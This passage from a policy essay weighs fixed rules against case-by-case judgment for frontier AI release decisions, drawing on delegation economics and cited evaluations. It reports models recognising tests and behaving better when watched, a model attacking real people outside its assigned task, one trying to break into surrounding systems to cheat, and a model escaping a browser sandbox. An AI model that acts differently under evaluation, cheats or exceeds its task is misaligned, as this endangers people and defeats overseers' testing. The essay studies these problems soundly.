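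Some thresholds last. Anthropic kept the description of its lower weapons threshold while rewriting the surrounding policy, probably because that threshold concerns help with known weapons for people with known levels of training. The AI research threshold concerns something that no model has yet done, and each new model gives the company reason to reconsider what it meant. Thresholds that models have already reached may therefore last longer than those they have not.

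### Waiting before writing the rule

In *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (2004), Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei treated uncertainty about a law's future usefulness as a reason for delay. They compared lawmaking to an irreversible investment, because a government can't recover what it spent on drafting and adjustment if circumstances change and the law turns out to be a poor one. If the government waits, it can still legislate later with better information. A law may therefore be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs.

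In the invented example, suppose a company thinks it equally likely that a new rule will last for 4 decisions or for 20. Writing it immediately would lose 3 million dollars in the first case and save 9 million in the second, for an average saving of 3 million. Suppose the company instead uses a standard for the first two decisions, long enough to learn whether the threshold is stable. If it is unstable, the company never writes the rule and loses nothing. If it is stable, the rule covers the remaining 18 decisions and saves 7.5 million dollars. The average saving rises to 3.75 million, so the option to wait is worth 0.75 million.

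Waiting saves money only if the company learns quickly. If it needed six decisions to find out, the rule would cover at most 14 more, and the average saving would fall to 2.25 million, less than it would save by acting at once. Kaplow doubts that courts learn much from delay, but that doubt applies less to frontier developers because each system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, gives some evidence of whether a threshold and its tests still work. The example also assumes that the decisions made in the meantime are equally safe. If one of them could cause a catastrophe, the administrative savings from waiting would be a poor reason to leave it without a rule.

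*From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, proposes a form of waiting in which developers work under closely supervised principles while policymakers urgently build up the government's own expertise and add more specific rules over time. Some requirements could be rules immediately, and the right level of detail might differ between safety practices.

The recommendation depends on the assumptions that risks are changing fast, that safety practices are immature, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a heavier use of rules might be preferable if these assumptions are contested. The first two already look weaker for the recurring safeguards against basic biological misuse than for AI research or novel weapons. Policymakers could start writing rules in one area while the assumptions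 still hold in others.

Whether practice has time to mature depends more on how many similar decisions occur while a threshold is in use than on how much time passes. Fast progress produces more decisions each year, but it also makes thresholds obsolete sooner. Anthropic faced the same question about the lower weapons threshold 13 times in a year, which gave practice time to settle. OpenAI adopted a general monitoring rule for its research clusters within weeks of the Hugging Face incident.

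A government would find it harder to keep up. California's annual review is frequent by the standards of legislation, yet Anthropic alone would release more than a dozen models between reviews at its 2026 pace. Legislators could let an agency set the numbers, as the European Union does, or require developers to keep their own rules current and show them to a supervisor. Even then, a model could cross one of the highest thresholds before anyone has a comparable case to learn from.

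### Recurring and first-of-a-kind decisions

The same release can raise both routine and novel questions. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 in September 2026, its safeguards against help with known weapons followed many similar cases, so a rule could settle that matter with little effort. But people had to study this particular model to find that it could not yet substitute for scarce experts in developing novel weapons. Specialists who probed its work found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research by relying on paper abstracts, and made scientific errors that users outside the field did not notice.

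Rules are plausible for decisions that recur often, including those about safeguards for the lower weapons threshold, short assessments for weaker models, updates that add no important ability, and monitoring of training runs. Rarer decisions include how to respond to failures that existing tests did not capture, like those of OpenAI's long-running model, and how Anthropic should release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. After an initial prompt, that model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for cyber defense, and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

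First-of-a-kind decisions can become routine. In June and September 2026, Anthropic again limited access to its Mythos models, but this time it also released each underlying model to the public as Fable, with added safeguards. OpenAI followed a similar path in cybersecurity. In March, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. OpenAI had adapted its approach from the one it used for the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. By July, it applied the High designation to the whole GPT-5.6 family.

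The first crossing of a top threshold has no such history. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. As of October 2026, Anthropic had not found any model over its thresholds for novel weapons or AI research. A rule written only for one of those first crossings would apply once. At the prices in the invented example, it would save $0.75 million in preparation and review, so a safer decision would have to justify any drafting cost above that.

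## Deciding after the evidence is in

Judging each frontier AI decision separately can be worth the extra cost if new test results lead to better decisions. Kaplow's basic model leaves out this possibility. A hypothetical example can show how much those results are worth and when a rule can achieve the same gain.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings society a benefit of 5 and, if the model is dangerous, also causes a harm of 100. Holding it back is worth 0. Without a test, release has an expected value of 5 − 0.1 × 100, or −5, so the developer should hold it back.

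Now suppose the developer can run a test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 80 percent of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test clears 10 of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones. If the developer releases those 730 and holds the rest, society gains 3,650 in benefits and loses 1,000 in harm. The net gain is 2,650, or 2.65 per model tested.

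Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves a choice, so a test that never changes the decision is worth nothing, however accurate it is. Without the test, the best choice was to hold, which is worth 0, so the test is worth 2.65. A perfect test would let the developer release all 900 safe models and no others, and would be worth 4.5.

Release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 5 percent, because the benefit is one-twentieth of the harm. A larger harm would lower that limit. The chance of danger is 10 in 730, or 1.4 percent, after a pass and 90 in 270, or about 33 percent, after a fail. The test is useful because these two chances fall on opposite sides of the limit.

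These figures seem to favor judgment at decision time. A rule such as "never release a model of this kind" yields 0, while waiting for the test before deciding yields 2.65.

### Writing the response in advance

A rule can also take the test result into account. Before training begins, the developer could write "release if the model passes, hold if it fails". This rule releases the same 730 models and earns the same 2.65. The developer doesn't yet know whether the model will pass, but can already work out the best response to either result from the initial chance of danger, the accuracy of the test, the benefit and the harm.

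A developer can wait for evidence and still follow a rule, if the rule sets in advance what to do with each result. It needs a standard, and has to judge what the evidence means once it arrives, only if nobody could have settled beforehand what to do with the result.

The same principle holds with more tests, though the rule gets longer. Twelve pass-or-fail tests have 4,096 possible combinations of results, which the rule's author could group or reduce to a score with a formula. That might be too much work for a decision that arises once. The standard would then be better because it takes less work to draft, not because the evidence is fresh.

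A requirement can include a number and still be a standard rather than a rule. "Release if the chance of danger is below 5 percent" gives the right answer in every version of the example, but someone still has to estimate that chance for each model. The requirement is a standard unless its author also fixes how to make the estimate.

### Scrutiny between training and deployment

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue more broadly for examining a system after training but before deployment. They call this stage "ex-interim", to distinguish it from ex-ante (before training) and ex-post (after deployment). In their main example, a lender builds an algorithm to decide who gets credit, and a regulator worries about too many risky loans.

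Before training, the regulator can only impose general restrictions, such as a ban on using certain information about borrowers. These restrictions are rigid because they take no account of the algorithm the lender later builds. After deployment, the regulator can look at how many borrowers defaulted. But defaults also depend on who applied and how the economy performed, so a regulator who penalizes defaults may be punishing the lender for bad luck.

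Between those stages, the regulator can examine the algorithm. For example, it can run a stress test to see how the algorithm would lend in a recession, and block the algorithm before it does any damage. Gillis and her co-authors argue that regulators can't do this with human decision-making, because nobody can write out a loan officer's full policy before the officer starts work.

The main drawback is cost. Counting defaults may be cheap, while examining a complex algorithm may require access to the training data and considerable expertise. A regulator could save money by waiting until something goes wrong before asking whether the algorithm had been acceptable at the time. That would still separate bad decisions from bad luck, but it would give up the chance to prevent the harm, which is the main purpose of regulation when the harm could be catastrophic.

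This argument supports late scrutiny more than late rule-writing. In the model Gillis and colleagues use, the regulator can check the finished algorithm against a fixed set of acceptable ones, or against a set that depends on the training data. Checking against the fixed set may take fewer resources. A pass mark that a developer chose years earlier and applies to a finished AI model works much like the fixed set.

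The model also assumes that the firm and the regulator both know how the training data relate to the conditions the algorithm will meet in use, so either could work out beforehand what each test result would imply. The assumption is fairly mild for a simple lending algorithm, which gives the same answer to the same application whether a regulator or a customer submits it. A frontier model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it.

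### When a pass means less than expected

Suppose the developer's staff find signs that the model recognized the test and behaved better because of it. The test still clears 80 percent of safe models but now flags only 50 percent of dangerous ones.

| Per 1,000 models | Test works as expected | Model recognizes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 50 |
| Safe models that pass | 720 | 720 |
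| Chance of danger after a pass | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Value per model under the if-then rule | 2.65 | −1.15 |
| Value per model with an unbiased, informed decision-maker | 2.65 | 0 |

After a pass, the chance of danger is now above the 5 percent limit. The rule still requires release and loses 1.15 per model on average. A decision-maker who knows the test has weakened will withhold the model and get 0. The table assumes that this person wants what is best for society. Someone who profits from release might find reasons to trust the pass.

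A fail remains a good reason to hold. The weakened test would flag 50 dangerous models and 180 safe ones, so a model that failed would have about a 22 percent chance of being dangerous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice about real tests. The paper, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), investigates an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its assigned task during a cybersecurity evaluation.

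In simulated repeats of that evaluation, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A developer could therefore decide in advance how to respond to a failed evaluation, and leave only the response to a pass to be decided after the results are in.

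The advantage of judgment also depends on how often tests weaken and how reliably people notice. If one model in five recognizes the test, following the rule yields an average of 1.89 per model. A decision-maker who always notices when a test is weak averages 2.12, a gain of 0.23. But holding a model after a sound test loses 2.65 on average, more than twice what the decision-maker gains by correctly distrusting a weak one. Wrongly distrusting about 11 percent of the sound tests would erase the whole gain.

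Slight doubts about a test are therefore a poor reason to depart from the rule. With the other figures unchanged, releasing on a pass is worthwhile if the test flags at least 62 percent of dangerous models. A decision-maker who is unsure whether the test flags 90 percent or 50 percent of them should hold the model back only if the lower figure is at least 70 percent likely.

If the rule's author had foreseen the problem, they could have added a clause requiring the developer to hold whenever recognition pushed the test below 62 percent, and specified how to measure this. The rule would then have earned 0 in the bad case, as the standard does. The standard does better only because of residual uncertainty, meaning what the author could not foresee or could not yet interpret.

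### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

Real triggers sometimes leave out things that matter a great deal. The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2017 to get money quickly to poor countries facing a serious outbreak. Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, and money for the response had been slow to arrive. Part of the facility worked as insurance. Investors bought bonds and would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met the contract's conditions on the number of deaths, spread between countries, growth in cases and time since the outbreak began.

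From 2018 to 2020, another Ebola outbreak killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The insurance paid nothing, because the contract required at least 20 deaths in a second country and only a few people died in neighboring Uganda. A separate cash fund in the same facility had looser conditions and did contribute to the response.

The insurance did pay out for Covid-19, but the outbreak didn't meet the conditions until mid-April 2020, about five weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. It paid about 196 million dollars, divided among 64 countries.

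An Ebola outbreak that stays mostly within one large country is easy to imagine, and the Bank could have included a condition for it. The requirement for deaths in a second country was a crude rule, and a more detailed one would have avoided the problem. The delay over Covid-19 is a better argument for judgment. Waiting for evidence of continued growth made sense if the aim was to avoid paying for outbreaks that soon fade, but Covid-19 spread around the world during the wait. By mid-March, an official with discretion would have had little reason to wait for more data.

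Discretion would also have had a drawback, because investors would have found it harder to price a bond that paid out whenever the Bank thought an outbreak serious enough, whereas they can estimate the odds that an outbreak will meet numerical conditions. The conditions were partly a way to attract private money, so the case is an imperfect guide to rules that a developer writes for itself.

### How models respond to being tested

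In the invented example, the test becomes much weaker because the model recognizes it. Such recognition is now common in real evaluations. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, rather than what it can do.

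A simple clause in a rule could not account for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the rule blocked release whenever a model suspected a test, it would stop a model like Mythos 5.2 almost regardless of whether it was safe, which would make the test useless. If the rule ignored suspicion, it could allow the release of too many dangerous models. The developer needs to know how much suspicion changes a model's behavior, and in which direction.

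Anthropic has published some evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses audits in which an investigator uses tools for reading a model's internal activity and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of a test appears connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

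As cheema points out, Anthropic's system card includes little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know. A developer that knows only the 43 percent figure cannot tell whether its test still catches 90 percent of dangerous models or only 50 percent.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and it misbehaved more. One would expect this if awareness of the test had been holding back bad behavior, although suppressing internal features might also disturb a model in other ways.

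The effect can change quickly from one model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of two Anthropic models on a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

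peralice did this work in a couple of days, reported the effect of only one added line, chosen as the most telling change from an earlier post, and calls the findings very tentative. Even so, they illustrate how hard it can be to decide in advance what a test will mean. Someone who wrote a rule from the Fable 5.1 results could reasonably have decided that whether a model knew about the test made little difference. Only four days before reporting this ability in Fable 5.2, peralice had written that current models lacked it.

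OpenAI's research suggests that tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared the agents' choices in safety evaluations with comparable choices in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations.

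The researchers then found that telling an agent it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly. This may help explain the Fable 5.2 result, since the added line revealed roughly what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

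A test that makes models look worse than they are would also reduce the value of the rule, and judgment might not do better. Suppose the test in the invented example still flags 90 percent of dangerous models but clears only 50 percent of safe ones. Releasing on a pass is then worth 1.3 instead of 2.65. After a fail, the chance of danger is still about 17 percent, so even a decision-maker who knows the test is too harsh will hold the model, and knowing about the flaw is no use because it doesn't change the decision.

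Developers can also try to improve the test. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, uses recent conversations between users and a deployed model, with identifying details removed, to recreate as realistically as possible how people would use the new model. The aim is to give models less reason to suspect a test, cover more situations, and make those situations more typical of real use.

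No matter how good the simulation is, the developer cannot compare a new model's behavior in tests with its behavior in public use until the public has used it. A decision-maker may therefore see that a model recognized a test but not know how far to trust the result. Someone applying a standard faces this uncertainty as much as someone writing a rule, but at least knows which model to worry about.

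### What further testing revealed about Astra

Evidence about what a model can do is often firmer than evidence about how it will behave. For example, OpenAI suspected that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and, after testing, concluded that it did.

The automated tests alone left some doubt. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen test material during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. V8 is the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On that version, Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less output. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

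Experts then directed the model at a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI based its finding on all this evidence.

Contamination, like test recognition, changes what a score means without changing the score. OpenAI's staff spotted the problem and replaced the test within weeks, whereas a fixed pass mark on the old benchmark could not have revealed the problem or led to a new test. But uncertainty that remains at one release can be covered by a rule at the next. Now that the problem is known, a rule could require future tests to use only flaws published after a model's training data ends.

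The final step would be harder to write as a rule. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the complete attacks it described in September were against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to use judgment to conclude that these results showed a more general ability. It could have set a required number of successful attacks in advance, but it would have had to choose the number before knowing which systems its experts could test or how hard each would be to attack.

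The September finding may have changed OpenAI's decisions less than the provisional one in August, which had already led to stricter security and a partial pause. An if-then rule could have required the same precautions, for example by treating any model as Critical until tests showed otherwise. By the measure used in the invented example, the September evidence was valuable only insofar as it changed decisions.

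Tests of the safeguards mattered more directly to release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

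These results are encouraging, but the clean record on cheating is less convincing if the model could tell it was being tested. A model that leaves tempting systems alone may be safe, or it may have recognized the test. A working attack on a browser, by contrast, proves that the model has the ability even if it suspected a test. OpenAI's case for release depended partly on the weaker kind of evidence, although it also planned to monitor Astra in use and stop actions that appeared unauthorized.

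### A randomized trial in a biology laboratory

Tests of computer skills can measure the dangerous ability fairly directly, because the attack takes place on a computer. In biology, a user must also do laboratory work, so a model's score on written questions may be a poor guide to how much it would help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of how much models help novices with such work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

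The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

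The trial's main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) achieved. The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent. They also tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

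The same AI models had done well on written biology tests. Some of those tests used expert questions, and the novices may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A rule that treated a high score on written tests as proof that a model helps novices in practice would therefore have had weak support in mid-2025.

The trial is not strong evidence of safety either. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users were both improving.

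In the invented example, suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds. A trial like this would then flag 36 percent of dangerous models. If it also clears 95 percent of safe ones, a model that passes still has about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous, which is too high for release. If a model has to triple the odds to count as dangerous, the trial flags 73 percent of dangerous models, and the chance after a pass falls to about 3 percent. The same pass can therefore support releasing the model or withholding it, depending on how much help counts as dangerous. A developer could settle that definition before the trial begins, which would remove one of the main questions left for judgment afterwards.

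Trials like this are also too slow to inform most individual releases. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy should adapt as new evidence arrives, but a developer could do this by revising its rules between releases. Once the results were public, a developer could use them to write a rule for the next model just as easily as to judge that model when it was ready.

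## When the decision-maker gains from going ahead

The comparison between judgment and an if-then rule so far assumes that the person judging wants what is best for society. But a developer usually profits from a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm if it went wrong. The developer may therefore have the strongest reason to misjudge the model, despite knowing the most about it.

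### A decision-maker who feels part of the harm

In the invented example, a release brings a benefit of 5 and, if the model is dangerous, a harm of 100. Suppose the decision-maker enjoys the whole benefit but feels only a share *s* of the harm. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, this person wants to release it whenever 5 is more than 100*ps*, which means whenever *s* is below 0.05/*p*. The cutoff depends on the test result:

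- After a pass on a sound test, *p* is 1.4 percent and the cutoff is 3.65. Anyone who feels no more than the full harm releases the model, which is the right choice.
- After a pass on a test that the model recognized, *p* is 6.5 percent and the cutoff is 0.77.
- After a fail on a test that the model recognized, *p* is 22 percent and the cutoff is 0.23.
- After a fail on a sound test, *p* is 33 percent and the cutoff is 0.15.

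The table shows the consequences for society. The averages assume, as before, that one model in five recognizes the test and that the decision-maker always notices.

| Share of harm felt | Choice | Value, sound test | Value, weakened test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.77 | Follows a sound test, holds after a weakened one | 2.65 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 0.23 to 0.77 | Releases on any pass, holds on any fail | 2.65 | −1.15 | 1.89 |
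| 0.15 to 0.23 | Follows a sound test, releases after a weakened one | 2.65 | −5 | 1.12 |
| Below 0.15 | Always releases | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| If-then rule | Releases on any pass, holds on any fail | 2.65 | −1.15 | 1.89 |

Judgment beats the rule only if the decision-maker feels more than 77 percent of the harm. Between 23 and 77 percent, the decision-maker knows the test has weakened but releases on a pass anyway, so judgment and the rule give the same result. Below 23 percent, the decision-maker uses the test's weakness as an excuse to ignore a fail. Below 15 percent, the test has no influence, and a flat ban, worth 0, would be better than judgment.

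An unbiased decision-maker does better than the rule by 0.23 per model, but one who always releases does worse by 6.89. Even if a decision-maker is probably unbiased, a 3 percent chance that they always release is therefore enough to cancel society's expected gain from using them instead of the rule.

A decision-maker's choices depend on its share of the harm relative to its share of the benefit. A company that captures a fifth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm makes the same choices as one that captures all of the benefit and bears half of the harm. Bias can also make a decision-maker too cautious. An official who gets blamed for accidents but no credit for useful products might hold back a model that passed a sound test. In this example, that would happen only if the official gave harm more than 3.65 times the weight it should have.

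### How much freedom to give a biased expert

Economists call the general problem delegation. A principal has authority over a decision, and an agent knows more about the case but wants something different. The principal cannot pay the agent to choose well and can only decide beforehand which choices to allow. In frontier AI, the principal could be a legislature or a company board adopting a safety framework, and the agent is whoever makes the decision when it arises.

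Bengt Holmström posed this problem in the 1970s, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved an important version of it in 1991. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses the same basic setup. An action can be any number, and the best action for the principal depends on circumstances that only the agent observes. The agent's preferred action is always higher than the principal's by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each wants to minimize the square of the distance between the action taken and their own preferred action, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad.

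For a frontier model, 0 could mean holding it back entirely and 1 releasing it to everyone without restrictions, with forms of limited access in between. Suppose that, before the evidence comes in, the best action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A developer with a free choice always goes *b* too far, so the loss is *b*² every time. If the principal instead fixes the action in advance, the best choice is 0.5 and the average loss is 1/12. Free discretion is better only if *b*² is less than 1/12, or *b* is below about 0.29.

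A ceiling that lets the developer choose any action up to 1 − *b* does better than either for any bias up to 0.5. When the best action is below 1 − 2*b*, the developer goes *b* too far, as before, which adds *b*²(1 − 2*b*) to the average loss. Otherwise, the developer stops at the ceiling, which is at most *b* above or below the best action, and this adds (2/3)*b*³. The total is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

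The ceiling should be the best single action for the cases in which it constrains the agent, a condition that Ball and Gao (2023) state for a wider class of problems in *Benefiting from Bias*. Here those cases run from 1 − 2*b* to 1, so the ceiling belongs at their midpoint, 1 − *b*.

| Average loss | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Best fixed action | 0.083 | 0.083 |
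| Ceiling at 1 − *b* | 0.029 | 0.075 |

With a bias of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8 and the developer reaches it in 40 percent of cases. Most of the benefit comes from the developer's knowledge, and the ceiling removes about a quarter of the loss that remains. With a bias of 0.4, the ceiling falls to 0.6 and the developer reaches it in 80 percent of cases. Free discretion now produces almost twice the loss of a fixed action, and the best ceiling reduces the fixed action's loss by only about a tenth. At a bias of 0.5, the developer always reaches the ceiling, so the ceiling works exactly like a fixed action.

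The cutoff of 0.29 is also the standard deviation of the best action, a measure of how far it typically lies from its average. With squared losses, free discretion beats a fixed action only when this residual uncertainty is larger than the bias, and this holds for any distribution. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly found that a principal does better to hand over a decision than to keep it and ask the agent for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

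Only uncertainty that the rule leaves unresolved counts in favor of discretion. Suppose an if-then rule uses test results to narrow the best action to a range half as wide, such as 0.2 to 0.7. The standard deviation falls to about 0.14, and the loss from a fixed action falls from 0.083 to 0.021. A developer with a bias of 0.2 still has a loss of 0.04, so it did better than a fixed action before but now does worse. Better tests can therefore weaken the case for discretion, if whoever writes the rule can say in advance what the results will mean.

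### When a ceiling is the wrong limit

Whether a ceiling is best depends on which cases are likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) show that a ceiling is best for most common distributions if the bias is small. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), they also find that limiting the agent to a single range of actions is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned. But if cases that call for a high action are rare enough compared with the bias, the principal does better to fix the action. A developer allowed some freedom would then go too far in many ordinary cases to get a few unusual ones right. The 2004 paper describes the fixed choice as "ignorant but unbiased". A fixed rule could be better for the most dangerous abilities, if nearly every model that has them needs tight restrictions.

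Sometimes the principal should rule out actions in the middle. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the best action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent has a bias of 0.1, so it prefers 0.5 or 1.0. If the principal allows only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent chooses the best action in both cases. With only a ceiling of 0.9, the agent would choose 0.5 when the best action is 0.4.

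Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that such gaps are common when only a few situations are possible. The agent then has to compromise in the lower ones instead of choosing exactly what it prefers. A moderate bias did no damage in the release example because of such a gap. The decision-maker could only release or hold, and the bias toward release was not enough to change the choice. If a developer can widen access by a few users at a time, even a small bias affects the outcome. A framework with a few clearly separated levels of access may leave less room for such bias, though it would fit some models less well.

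All these results assume the principal knows how likely each situation is, but for a new generation of frontier models there may be no reliable estimate. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) instead look for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst situation. If the principal cannot randomize, full discretion between 0 and 1 is best for a bias up to 0.5, and a fixed action is best above that. Under any rule that lets the agent respond to circumstances, there is some situation in which the agent goes too far by the full *b*.

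This weakens the argument for a ceiling less than it seems to, because a ceiling at 1 − *b* also never misses by more than *b*. It ties with full discretion in the worst case and does better on average if the best action is spread evenly. He and colleagues also find that randomizing the limits would do better than any of these, but a regulator might struggle to defend setting safety restrictions at random.

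The principal may also not know how biased the agent is, which seems likely when a law covers several developers with different finances and leaders. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a single ceiling for everyone is still best when the principal's losses rise steeply enough as mistakes get larger. In that case, a legislature could set a limit without first working out which developers deserve more trust.

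### Discretion in applying a rule

Legal scholars have studied the same tradeoff in courts. *Optimal Discretion in the Application of Rules* (Shavell 2005, journal version 2007) considers anyone who applies a rule on behalf of others, such as a judge or a manager deciding on promotions. Discretion lets these people use information that the rule leaves out, but it also lets them pursue their own aims where these differ from society's.

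Shavell gives two reasons why the rule leaves the information out. The first is that a higher court could not check it. A judge may see that a defendant feels remorse, but a rule that reduced sentences for remorse would be hard to enforce. The second is that the circumstances are too particular for anyone to have described them beforehand. Only the second reason matches residual uncertainty as the release example treats it. The first would justify discretion even if the rule's author had foreseen everything. For example, an experienced tester may think that a model is behaving strangely but be unable to prove it to a reviewer. Such impressions are valuable if the tester is honest, but they are also the easiest evidence for a biased decision-maker to invent or ignore.

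The most direct remedy is to limit the choices, as when a law sets a sentence of one to five years. Shavell also considers rewarding or penalizing adjudicators according to their decisions, monitoring how they work, and letting the losing party appeal. These remedies look weaker for a frontier developer than for a judge. A developer already earns revenue by releasing, so any other incentive has to outweigh that revenue. Appeals work in court because a disappointed litigant knows about the ruling and has a reason to challenge it. The people a careless release would endanger may not know that anyone made a decision, and they rarely have the test results.

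A fixed rule still leaves some discretion. The economists Gennaioli and Shleifer point out that trial judges have some freedom in how they select and describe the facts to which they apply the law. A developer has similar freedom if the rule is to release a model that passes a test, but how to run the test is left open. Suppose the developer in the release example may repeat the sound test and release the model if it passes any attempt. If the attempts are independent, allowing five reduces the value of the rule from 2.65 to 0.61. Allowing seven reduces it to −0.46, which is worse than never releasing. A rule meant to restrain a biased developer therefore has to specify the number of attempts and how to combine the results, as well as the pass mark.

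### Firms that act to shape the standard

A government can also adopt an open standard, see what companies do, and decide afterwards what to require. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) analyze this approach in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, using the example of bank capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but only each bank knows what holding more would cost it. The regulator must set one requirement for all banks.

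Under a standard, the regulator tells banks to take due care, observes how much capital they hold, estimates their costs from this, and then sets the requirement. Banks that guessed the requirement wrong then pay to adjust.

With many small banks, this can work well. In one numerical example, extra capital has a public benefit of 0.5 per bank. It costs some banks 0.1 and others 1, and adjusting later costs 0.05. The regulator considers every proportion of low-cost banks equally likely, so the average cost is 0.55. Because this exceeds the benefit, the best rule demands no extra capital and gains nothing. The standard gains an average of 0.076 per bank, because the banks' early choices reveal how many of them have low costs. When Kotowski and colleagues make extreme proportions less likely, the gain falls to 0.046, because the regulator is less uncertain and has less to learn by waiting.

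A single large bank has a reason to hide its costs. If holding little capital led the regulator to conclude that capital was expensive, a low-cost bank would hold little too. In the simple version with two levels of capital, the regulator therefore learns nothing about the bank's costs from its first move. If adjusting is expensive, the bank can also hold little capital and rely on the regulator not to demand a costly change. A rule avoids this because the regulator commits to a requirement before the bank acts.

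At intermediate adjustment costs, however, a standard can do better than a rule even with one large bank that acts strategically. The bank starts with a high level of capital, and the regulator then permits a lower one, knowing that only a bank with high costs will find it worth paying to reduce its capital. A comparable AI developer would launch with heavy safeguards and remove them only if they turned out to be very expensive.

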